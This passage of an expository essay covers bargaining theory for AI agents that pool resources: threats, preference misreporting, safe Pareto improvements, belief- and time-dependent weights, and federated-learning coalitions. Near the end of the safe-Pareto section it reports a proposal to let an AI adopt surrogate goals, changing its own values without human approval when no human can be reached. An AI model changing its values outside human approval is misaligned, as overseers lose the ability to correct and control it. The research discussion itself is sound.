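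The formula also shows why threats are useful, since A gains when b falls as well as when a rises. If A could credibly threaten damage that would leave B at −6 without a deal, Nash's solution would move to (7.5, 5), and A would never have to do the damage. Once the solution is no longer at project 2, A gains even from a threat that would hurt A if carried out, as long as it would hurt B more than twice as much. B has the same incentive, so both may spend resources on weapons that neither intends to use.

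A threat that would harm the member who carries it out works only if the other side believes it, so members have a reason to commit in advance. The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either learns of the other's. They could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but an AI known to back down invites higher demands. Letting AIs read each other's code doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency makes cooperative commitments easier to verify, but can also make aggressive ones more credible and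 so more attractive.

### Misreporting goals

So far, everyone has known everyone's payoffs. Now suppose that A and B each report their own payoffs and a mediator applies Nash's rule to the reports. If A claims that project 2 is worth only 4 to it instead of 7, the rule compensates A by running project 1 with probability 1/4. A's true payoff rises to 7.75 and B's falls to 4.5, the same as if A had bought the hardware, but lying costs A less.

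B can lie too. If B claims that project 2 is worth only 3 to it while A claims 4, project 2 looks worse for both than some lottery between projects 1 and 3. The mediator then runs project 1 with a probability of about 54% and project 3 otherwise. The true payoffs are about 5.4 and 3.7, so both members do worse than if both had told the truth. Economists have long known about this problem. *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*, a collection of papers, includes two articles on distorted preferences, from 1979 and 1981, in its section on manipulation.

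The members might look for a better scheme than Nash's rule, one that makes honesty worthwhile. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on such schemes for a seller and a buyer of a single item. Critch and Russell suggest extending their work to agents that make decisions over time. Each trader knows only its own value for the item, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. The theorem rules out any scheme that does all of the following:

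- trades exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- gives both traders a reason to report honestly
- leaves neither expecting to lose by taking part
- needs no money from outside

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best scheme that meets the other conditions, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, which yields about 84% of the possible gains.

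The theorem shows that honest reporting prevents some worthwhile deals under these conditions, not that it is impossible. It also has little bearing on A and B, who aren't trading an item for money and may each be confident that project 2 beats both outside options. In that case a mediator could offer project 2 or nothing, which requires no reports and so gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also assumes that values are private. AI members might be able to inspect each other's goals, but this would be hard with language models, whose preferences researchers can still only estimate from their choices.

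### When members accept different fairness rules

Honest members who know everything about each other can still fail to agree on a bargaining rule. A prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives it 7.25 instead of 7, while B prefers Nash's, which gives it 6 instead of 5.5. Each can defend its choice with reasonable axioms. If neither gives way, they end up with (2, 1). Each then gets about 5 units less than it would under either rule, although the choice of rule changes each member's payoff by half a unit at most.

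Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this kind of failure between agents that different developers train separately. They call it normative disagreement when the agents pursue inconsistent welfare functions, which are formulas for scoring how good an outcome is for the group. In their simplest example, two players each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing B gives the highest total, both choosing S gives the worse-off player the most, and a fair coin flip between these two outcomes, worth (3, 1.5) on average, maximises the product of the payoffs. The disagreement arises because the game is asymmetric. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin flip would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function.

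The experiments used two learning methods in four environments. In the two environments with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated when paired. In the two asymmetric bargaining environments, paired agents did slightly worse if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they did not. Separate runs of the method that uses no explicit welfare function also settled on different efficient outcomes, and their agents then failed to coordinate. In the more complex bargaining environment, some agents also mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

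As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function from that set, the agent picks again at random from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in it. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either the highest total or a more equal split ends up with the more equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a less flexible agent, and if both do so, coordination fails again. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which removes the problem of misreporting.

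### Changing the delegates' instructions

Members who can't agree on a rule may still be able to make their disagreement less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who send delegates to play a game for them. By default, each principal tells its delegate to do its best in the original game. A safe Pareto improvement is a set of changed instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as the default would have, however the delegates would have played. The principals don't need to predict the outcome or agree on what would be fair.

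In the main example, two countries claim a desert with oil under it. Each can send an army or an unarmed leader, and can either demand the desert or refrain. If both send armies and demand it, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other 0, and if both refrain, each gets 1. An army always beats an unarmed leader, so by default both countries arm. If both come unarmed, the payoffs are the same except that if both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1.

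The countries now forbid their delegates to bring an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were worth −3. To the delegates, the payoffs are the same as in the armed game, so they should make the same demands as before. But where there would have been a war, each country now gets 1. If each delegate would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. It also rises for any other pattern of play that might have led to war.

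A country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion, so each instruction applies only if the other side gives a matching one. Otherwise, the delegate sends the army with a demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can form an equilibrium if the default gives each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Principals also need a way to make the instructions binding.

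Sometimes one principal can make both better off by acting alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. The robots work better when they choose the same project, but their owners prefer different ones. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal from the resource, so robot 2 wastes effort guarding it. Robot 1's owner can forbid theft and adjust its robot's goals so that the contest over which project to choose stays the same. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners do better in every outcome. If both robots choose project 1, for example, the payoffs rise from (2, 4) to (3, 5).

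The approach suggests a way out of A and B's dispute over rules. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) have agents bargain as they otherwise would, but move to a better outcome if their demands clash. They call this step renegotiation. A could keep demanding (7.25, 5.5) and B could keep demanding (7, 6), while both accept a fallback of (7, 5.5), which they can reach with a lottery. The fallback gives each member what it would have got by giving in completely, so neither gains by provoking a clash, and both do far better than (2, 1).

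### How often such improvements exist

Newer work extends the idea beyond delegates. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses it to compare whole games, such as different sets of rules a designer might impose, without predicting how people would play them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements built from commitments that others can check afterwards. Its "token games" are a central tool in the latest work. In a token game, the players agree in advance what they will really do after each result, then make moves that have no effect in themselves, such as writing words on paper.

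In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested how often the methods work on 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. Changing delegates' goals, as in the desert example, produced a safe Pareto improvement in 6.4% of the games. Token games did so in 9.0%, and token games with payments between the players in 46.3%. But in 71% of the games where token games with payments worked, only one player could gain and the other broke even. Real disputes are unlikely to look like games with random payoffs, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

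They also describe a scheme that brings in an outsider. In Chicken, two players who both dare get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Every outcome except the crash adds up to 6. The players could choose their moves with tokens, commit never to crash for real, and sell a certificate before they play. If both choose "dare", they take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to whoever holds the certificate, which leaves each of them at −9, just as a crash would. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 would value the certificate at 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. The players split the price, so each gains a third of a unit in every outcome and their incentives stay the same. This requires utility that the players can transfer like money, and a buyer who can't influence the game.

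### Where safe Pareto improvements can fail

The argument depends on delegates playing two games the same way if the payoffs match. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context and labels can affect people's choices, but they set such cases aside. The assumption looks doubtful for today's language models, because rewording a question can change their answers. Because an unarmed clash is harmless, a model might also treat it that way, whatever its instructions.

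Members may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Payments make disagreement more likely because they allow many more ways to divide the gains. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, the players wanted different improvements in 8.4% of all games when they could use token games with payments, compared with 0.2% with the original method. If the players can't agree, they play the original game. Each player's preferred improvement depends on how it expects the original game to go, and it may misstate that expectation to gain an advantage. In Chicken, for example, both players might claim to expect that the other will swerve.

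An arrangement that makes conflict less harmful may also encourage tougher bargaining, because a principal that knows a clash will do little harm may send a more aggressive delegate than it otherwise would. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes that an agent should make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the arrangement. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this can be enough for each agent to want to join under certain assumptions, including that agents commit simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents.

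The order in which an agent makes commitments is especially important for defending against threats. One proposal is for an agent to give its successor a surrogate goal, an added concern meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally valued. The successor must be as willing to give in to these new threats as to the old ones, or nobody will make them. If someone then carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, the original goal is unharmed. But if an agent makes its other commitments first, it may bargain recklessly because it knows that any threat will target something it doesn't care about. The Center therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. It also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. It suggests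 an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, though developers would then have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applies.

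## Joint objectives when members disagree about facts or discount the future differently

So far, A and B have agreed about what each project will deliver, and neither has cared when. Fixed weights suit members like that. If members disagree about the facts, each can expect to do better when the weights depend on what happens. If they discount the future at different rates, the weights need to change over time. In either case, a member whose weight is fair when it joins may later have almost no weight.

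### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell use the example of a robot that Alice and Bob own together. The robot will see a cake and then give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob or give each of them half. To each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

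Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy. Both prefer it to an even split, even though it amounts to a bet on the cake's color, which neither cares about. A robot that served only one of them would get that person 30, so each expects a dilution of 3 under the bet and 10 under the split.

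A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Once it has seen the cake, the colour doesn't change what a slice is worth to anyone. Whatever the colour, Bob gets the whole cake if Alice's weight is less than half of his, the robot cuts the cake if her weight is between half and twice his, and Alice gets the whole cake if her weight is more than twice his. At exactly half of Bob's weight, cutting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot could let the colour break the tie. But Alice would still never get more than half a cake, worth 20. The same is true for Bob when Alice's weight is exactly twice his, so no fixed weights give both of them 27.

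### How the weights move

The missing factor is the probability each member assigned to the colour. Before anyone sees the cake, Alice and Bob can choose a whole policy by maximising a fixed-weight sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her payoff from a red cake plus 0.1 times her payoff from a green one. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. The red-cake part of the sum is therefore 0.9 times Alice's weighted payoff plus 0.1 times Bob's. A robot that sees a red cake must keep those factors to follow the policy they chose.

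Critch and Russell's Pareto-optimal control theorem extends this to any sequence of observations and actions. A policy is Pareto-optimal for members A and B if and only if, for some starting weights, it always chooses the action a that maximises

w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o, a] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[U_B | o, a].

Here o is everything the process has observed, and P_A(o) is the probability A originally assigned to those observations, given the actions the process took. E_A[U_A | o, a] is the utility A would now expect from action a, assuming the process follows its policy afterwards. The process thus evaluates each member's interests using that member's own beliefs, and multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member originally assigned to the observations.

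If Alice's and Bob's weights both start at 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A green cake changes Alice's weight to 0.05 and Bob's to 0.45.

| Robot's choice | Score if the cake is red | Score if the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Half each | 10 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The robot therefore carries out the bet, and it would do so for any ratio of starting weights between 2:9 and 9:2. A milder disagreement would not lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, a red cake would change the weights to 0.3 and 0.2. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score 9 and cutting it would score 10, so the robot would cut it. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would shrink by the same factor, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

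Small disagreements compound over many observations because the factors multiply. If A gave each of ten events a 60% probability, B gave each 40%, and all ten happened, equal starting weights become about 58:1 in A's favor. A member that gave zero probability to something that happens permanently loses all its weight.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, points out that the calculation looks just like Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence. The process acts as if either Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and which goal is correct, and it is uncertain which of them it is. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction that comes from the mathematics. The colour of a cake is evidence about who forecasts better, but not about whose goals deserve more attention, and Bob loses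 influence only because he staked it on his forecast.

### An agent that settles the bet

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent that follows this rule and ran it in a small simulated grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach one goal and is certain that every move will succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach a different goal and believes that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

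In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, but after eight moves it turned around and went to principal 1's. Principal 1 had been certain that all eight moves would succeed, while principal 2 had given this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Principal 2's relative weight had therefore fallen to about 17% of its starting value. In a slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to principal 2's goal.

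Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would value the rest of the run. From each point in the run, they simulated the agent 100 times in the world the loser believed in. In the first run, the estimate for principal 2 stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second, the estimate for principal 1 collapsed after one move. The experiment illustrates the theorem rather than testing it, since it uses one small grid and principals who never change their minds. But it suggests that a losing member may be content for most of a project and then suddenly want to leave.

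### Reopening the deal

If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing. He accepted that risk because he thought it was small, but after losing he has nothing more to gain from the deal and will take back half the cake if he can. Alice can foresee this, so she has little reason to give up her claim to a green cake in return for a promise that Bob won't keep. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their policies make agreements more attractive only if the principals will still honour them after the implicit bets are settled.

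Critch replies to doubts about shifting weights that members who reject them forgo policies that both would prefer. This is a good answer to someone who objects to the rule while choosing the policy, but it gives Bob no reason to hand over the cake once he sees that it is red. The members need a way to bind themselves, or they must limit their bets so that the loser still does better by staying than by leaving.

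The rule also gives members a reason to lie about their beliefs, which Critch lists among the unsolved problems. Suppose Alice claims to think both colours equally likely, while Bob is honest. After a red cake the weights are 0.25 and 0.05, so Alice still gets all of it. After a green cake they are 0.25 and 0.45, and the robot cuts the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Given her true beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects only 18, less than the 20 he would get if they simply agreed to share. If Bob tells the same lie, the robot always cuts the cake, each gets 20, and they lose the benefit of the bet.

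### Agreement for contradictory reasons

A different objection is that Alice and Bob should not bet even if both would pay up. Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a unanimous preference carries no authority when people hold it for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and welcomes that. The other group expects, and wants, a little more convenience with the traditions left intact. Mongin concludes that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

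Alice and Bob's agreement is spurious in the same sense. They expect 27 each, or 54 in total, from a policy that will give one of them 30 and the other nothing. Someone who thought both colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, whereas an even split would give each of them 20. The problem extends beyond the cake example. Mongin shows that if events can be divided as finely as one likes, then whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

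*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) explains why this kind of trade seems worse than ordinary trade. Tastes cannot be mistaken, so people who trade because their tastes differ can all be right, but if they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be wrong. The paper's test therefore requires both unanimous preference and a single belief that would justify each person's preference. The cake bet fails this test when compared with an even split, because Alice would need the chance of red to be above two thirds and Bob would need it to be below one third. It passes when compared with getting no cake, since any belief that gives both colours some chance would justify both preferences.

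Members who want to avoid such bets could pool their beliefs separately from their goals. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that a group need respect a unanimous choice only when members hold identical beliefs about the events that determine its outcome. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, which statisticians call linear pooling. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's robot would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and would always cut the cake.

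Under this scheme, people who predicted well still gain influence over the process's later beliefs when it updates an average of everyone's probabilities by Bayes's rule, but the weights on their utilities don't change. After seeing that the cake is red, the robot would give Alice's opinion nine times as much weight as Bob's on related questions, but it would still cut the cake in half.

Mongin describes an impossibility theorem for groups whose members differ in both beliefs and goals. A process that has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and that respects every unanimous preference, must adopt some member's beliefs or some member's goals. Under the strict form of unanimity, no such process exists. Critch and Russell's process avoids this because it doesn't value cake on a single scale, and a slice for Alice counts for more if the cake is red. Gilboa and colleagues instead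 keep the single scale and allow the process to overrule some unanimous preferences.

Mongin's argument is about what should persuade an impartial observer. A prospective member deciding whether to join has only its own beliefs to go on, and by those beliefs the bet is better. This supports Critch's reply as a prediction about which agreements members will sign, but it does not show that the members benefit. Measuring a joint policy's success by what members expected at the start would count gains that cannot all occur.

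Mongin extends his objection to cases with no uncertainty. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will bring convenience and end the old way of life. One group wants only the convenience, the other wants only to end the old way of life, and each accepts the effect it doesn't want to get the one it does. He thinks their agreement is spurious too. This seems to go too far for a shared decision process, because A and B may like project 2 for entirely different reasons, but neither is mistaken about what it will get.

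### Sharing information before betting

Members may disagree only because they know different things. Critch and Russell rule this out by assuming that each member knows the others' beliefs and still does not want to revise its own. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their beliefs after each has seen their own evidence are common knowledge between them, those beliefs must be equal. This makes the assumption demanding, because rational members whose beliefs are common knowledge can keep disagreeing only if they started from different probabilities.

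Without such an exchange, people can agree on a misleading probability. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew a white one too. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is 10%. But the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. The two people will reach the same conclusion once they hear each other's answers.

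*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted form of unanimity can commit a group to a preference that every member would abandon if they pooled their private information. It adds that a planner who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted form already knows enough to pool that information.

Members would therefore do well to share evidence first and bet, if at all, only on the disagreements that remain. They may need an incentive to share, and Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in exchange for what Bob knows. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* adds that the betting rule gives poor results for the group when the process is better informed than its members, and recommends trying to unify their probabilities. That would remove both the disagreement and the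 bets, but members with different starting assumptions may not agree on whose probabilities to adopt.

### Members who discount at different rates

Even when members agree on the facts, fixed weights are not safe if some members are more patient than others. A member's discount factor measures its patience. It is the value the member puts on a reward one step from now, as a fraction of the same reward today. A reward five steps away counts for 59% of its full value with a factor of 0.9, and about 3% with a factor of 0.5.

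In his paper on time preferences, Silviu Pitis starts with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted values for the two objectives.

| Plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
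| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same comparison, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. If the two objectives belonged to different members, the patient member would get nothing, even though the process gave both equal weight in every choice.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He asks for a joint preference that meets the following conditions:

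- The members and the shared process all maximise expected utility.
- Their preferences are dynamically consistent, so the plan that each prefers today for tomorrow is the one it will prefer when tomorrow comes.
- If every member is indifferent between two plans, so is the process.
- The method works for any members who meet these conditions, whatever their discount factors, and each member's preferences make some difference.

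He also assumes at first that preferences are Markovian, meaning they depend on the current state of the world and not on how it came about. Under this assumption, no joint preference meets all the conditions if there are at least three policies and none is a lottery over the other two.

To see why, take members with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Dynamic consistency implies that the value of a plan is today's reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the joint value is a weighted sum of the members' values, with the same weights in every state. Now take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only from tomorrow. Lotteries over policies can make the patient member indifferent between the plans while the impatient member still prefers one of them. Suppose that tomorrow the impatient member will prefer that plan by d units of utility, and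 that this member's weight is w.

Today, the difference is worth 0.5d to the impatient member, so the joint values of the two plans differ by 0.5wd. Tomorrow, the joint values will differ by wd, and the process multiplies that difference by its own discount factor to get today's difference. Its discount factor must therefore be 0.5. By the same argument with the members' roles swapped, it must also be 0.9. No discount factor can be both, so the process cannot represent the members' combined interests with a reward that ignores history. This contradiction would not arise if the members had the same discount factor.

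### Weights that keep track of time

Pitis's repair is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the process multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor γᵢ and divides it by a common factor γ:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ/γ.

The common factor scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between plans from the same starting point. Pitis leaves open how to set it, and regards this as a question about values rather than mathematics. The process has to store only one extra number for each objective. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

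This stops the agent from procrastinating. After one step of play, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing once more before starting work now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work immediately scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as it had planned.

The impatient member's weight falls to 56% of the patient member's after one step, 31% after two and about 5% after five. Replanning from scratch with the original weights would restore it to 100%, which is how the agent came to play forever. When members differ in both beliefs and patience, the two corrections multiply. To keep its share of influence, the impatient member in this example would have to assign 1.8 times as much probability as the patient member does to what happens at each step.

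These trades over time are easier to defend than the cake bet because both members can gain without either being wrong about anything. The impatient member gets more of what it wants early on, and the patient one gets more later. Pitis asks, but does not settle, whether there might be an objective discount factor that the process could apply to everyone, as it might apply shared probabilities. Evidence can correct a belief about a cake, but it is less clear what could show that a member is too impatient.

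### How long the first agreement should bind

A process that uses these weights always follows the preferences its members had at the start. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods, because preferences change and later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He also rejects a rule that treats every moment alike and looks for the best unchanging policy. In the example, that rule would make the agent work from the first step, although playing once before working raises the value of the plan from 3.00 to 3.20.

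One compromise is to reset the weights after a fixed number of steps. The first decision-maker loses little, since it cares so little about the distant future. If an agent plays once and then works for 30 steps, then whatever happens after that, it has already done better by the first step's standards than an agent that always works. The drawback is that each reset restores the original weights all at once, so the agent plays again.

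Pitis prefers "historical discounting," in which the influence of past weights fades gradually. At each step, a member's new weight is η times the weight carried forward plus 1 − η times the weight the member would have in a fresh agreement. He tests this on an agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps, until it values play only as an occasional break from work.

| Share carried forward (η) | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
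|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first decision-maker gives up only 0.002 of its 3.200, and the agent still adapts to its new tastes eventually. This is a single numerical example, and the loss might be larger with other preferences. The method offers a compromise to members who might otherwise demand a new agreement. An impatient member whose weight has fallen to 5% has a strong reason to ask for one, but it has less to gain by asking if the existing agreement restores some of its weight on a known schedule.

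## When pooled capability outweighs a compromised goal

Once the members have agreed on the weights and how they will change, each can estimate how well the joint policy will serve its own goal. Each must still decide whether the extra capability is worth the compromise, which depends on how fast capability grows as members pool resources and how much their goals overlap.

### A condition for joining

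The following model is only an illustration. Each of n members brings one unit of compute, and a process running on n units produces n^p units of output. If p is 1, doubling the compute doubles the output. Returns diminish if p is below 1, and there are economies of scale if it is above 1. The joint policy's fit, q, is the value a member gets from it as a fraction of what an equally capable policy devoted to that member would give. Dilution, measured as a fraction, is then 1 − q. A member working alone gets 1, so joining pays when

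q × n^p > 1.

The table gives the fit at which a member breaks even.

| Members | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Goals are strictly rival if whatever the process does for one member is lost to the others. With equal treatment, q is then 1/n, and each member gets n^p/n, which exceeds 1 only if p is above 1. At p = 1.3, ten rivals who pool their compute each get about twice what they would get alone, while at p = 0.5 each gets about a third. Members whose goals overlap can gain even when returns diminish.

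Large groups have less reason to grow. At p = 1, a lone agent benefits from taking on a partner if it loses less than half its fit. A group of nine that admits a tenth member gains only a ninth in output, so each existing member benefits only if it loses less than 10% of its fit. The tenth agent may want to join even when admitting it would leave the existing members worse off.

Members who contribute more need a better fit to gain from pooling. If one brings four units of compute and another brings one, then at p = 1 the larger needs a fit above 0.8 and the smaller needs one above 0.2. If their goals are strictly rival, the two fits can add up to at most 1, so neither member can gain without the other losing. At p = 1.3 the thresholds fall to about 0.75 and 0.12, which leaves 13% of the output to bargain over.

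A and B both meet the condition easily. The cluster would be worth 10 to A if A had it to itself, and A's outside option is worth 2, so pooling multiplies A's capability by five. A therefore needs a fit of only 0.2, and Project 2 gives it 0.7. B needs 0.125 and gets 0.75. These ratios are valid only if a payoff of 0 means getting nothing, because adding a constant to a member's utilities would change them.

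The model's main weakness is its assumption that fit is a fixed number, unrelated to what each member could do alone. Researchers have worked out the exact gain and dilution for members who pool data.

### Hospitals that pool their data

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) studies federated learning, in which several parties train models on their own data and combine the models without exchanging the data. Its example is a group of hospitals that want to know how well a procedure works. Each has too few patients for a reliable answer, but patients differ between hospitals, so a combined model may be wrong for all of them.

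In the simplest case, each hospital wants to estimate an average for its own patients. Let μ be the typical variance of one observation around a hospital's true average, and σ² the variance of the true averages between hospitals. A hospital that works alone with n samples has an expected squared error of μ/n. If several hospitals combine their estimates in proportion to their sample sizes, hospital j's expected error is

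μ/N + σ² × [(N − n_j)² + the sum of the other hospitals' squared sample sizes]/N²,

where N is the total number of samples. The first term is the error from noise, which shrinks as the data grow. The second is the bias that comes from using other hospitals' patients. If M hospitals have n samples each, the formula becomes

μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M.

The second term is the dilution, because a hospital with the same number of samples, all from its own patients, would have only the first term. Two equal hospitals gain by joining when σ²/2 < μ/(2n), which simplifies to n < μ/σ². The threshold is the same for larger groups of equal hospitals. It is ten samples per hospital when μ = 10 and σ² = 1, the values Donahue and Kleinberg use throughout.

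| Samples each | Error alone | Error in a pair | Error in a group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A group of three has a dilution of 0.67 in both rows. With five samples each, pooling cuts the noise from 2 to 0.67, so the hospitals accept the dilution. With 25 samples each, a hospital working alone has an error of only 0.4, so no reduction in noise could make up for the dilution. Because dilution is a fixed amount here, hospitals that already do well alone have less reason to compromise. In the compute model it was a percentage, and equal members faced the same condition however much each brought.

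### Which groups hold together

Donahue and Kleinberg call an arrangement core-stable if no set of players could form a new group in which all of them would do better. When all players have the same number of samples, the only core-stable arrangement is one group containing everyone if that number is below the threshold, and everyone working alone if it is above. At the threshold, all arrangements are equally good.

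Players of different sizes can want different partners. Suppose hospitals a and b have 5 samples each and c has 25.

| Arrangement | a's error | b's error | c's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| a and b together, c alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| b and c together, a alone | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Hospital c would like one small partner, which would reduce its noise without pulling the model far from its own patients. But the small hospitals, a and b, would rather join each other, because a model shared with c would mostly reflect c's patients. The only stable arrangement is for a and b to pool while c works alone. Pooling all three is close to stable, since a and b would each lose just 0.05 compared with their best arrangement and c would lose 0.01 compared with working alone.

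It isn't always possible to find a core-stable arrangement. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if players come in two sizes and the larger ones are above the threshold, some arrangement is individually stable, meaning that no single player wants to move to a group that would accept it. In the arrangement their algorithm finds, however, several players may still gain by leaving together.

Much of the conflict disappears if each hospital can adapt the shared model. In one version, each hospital mixes the shared model with its local model in whatever proportion suits it. Three hospitals with 25 samples each then have an error of about 0.32, compared with 0.4 alone and 0.8 with a single shared model. Some sharing always helps, so no hospital would do better by leaving to work alone. But several may still want to leave together. When three hospitals have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300, the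 three small ones have an error of 0.278 as a trio and 0.280 with the large one included.

In the most flexible version, each hospital receives all the local models and chooses a separate weight for each model. In the group of four, the small hospitals then have an error of 0.269. Adding a member can no longer harm a hospital, because the hospital can give an unhelpful model zero weight, so every hospital does best in the group that includes all of them.

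Hospitals can personalise a model because it can be copied and adjusted, but A and B can't do the same with a cluster that runs one project. The analysis also assumes that a hospital doesn't know whether its patients are unusual. Donahue and Kleinberg note that a hospital whose true average lies far from the rest may have a much larger error than expected. Agents usually know their own goals, so one with unusual goals is likely to see the problem before it joins.

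### Sharing the machine and keeping separate goals

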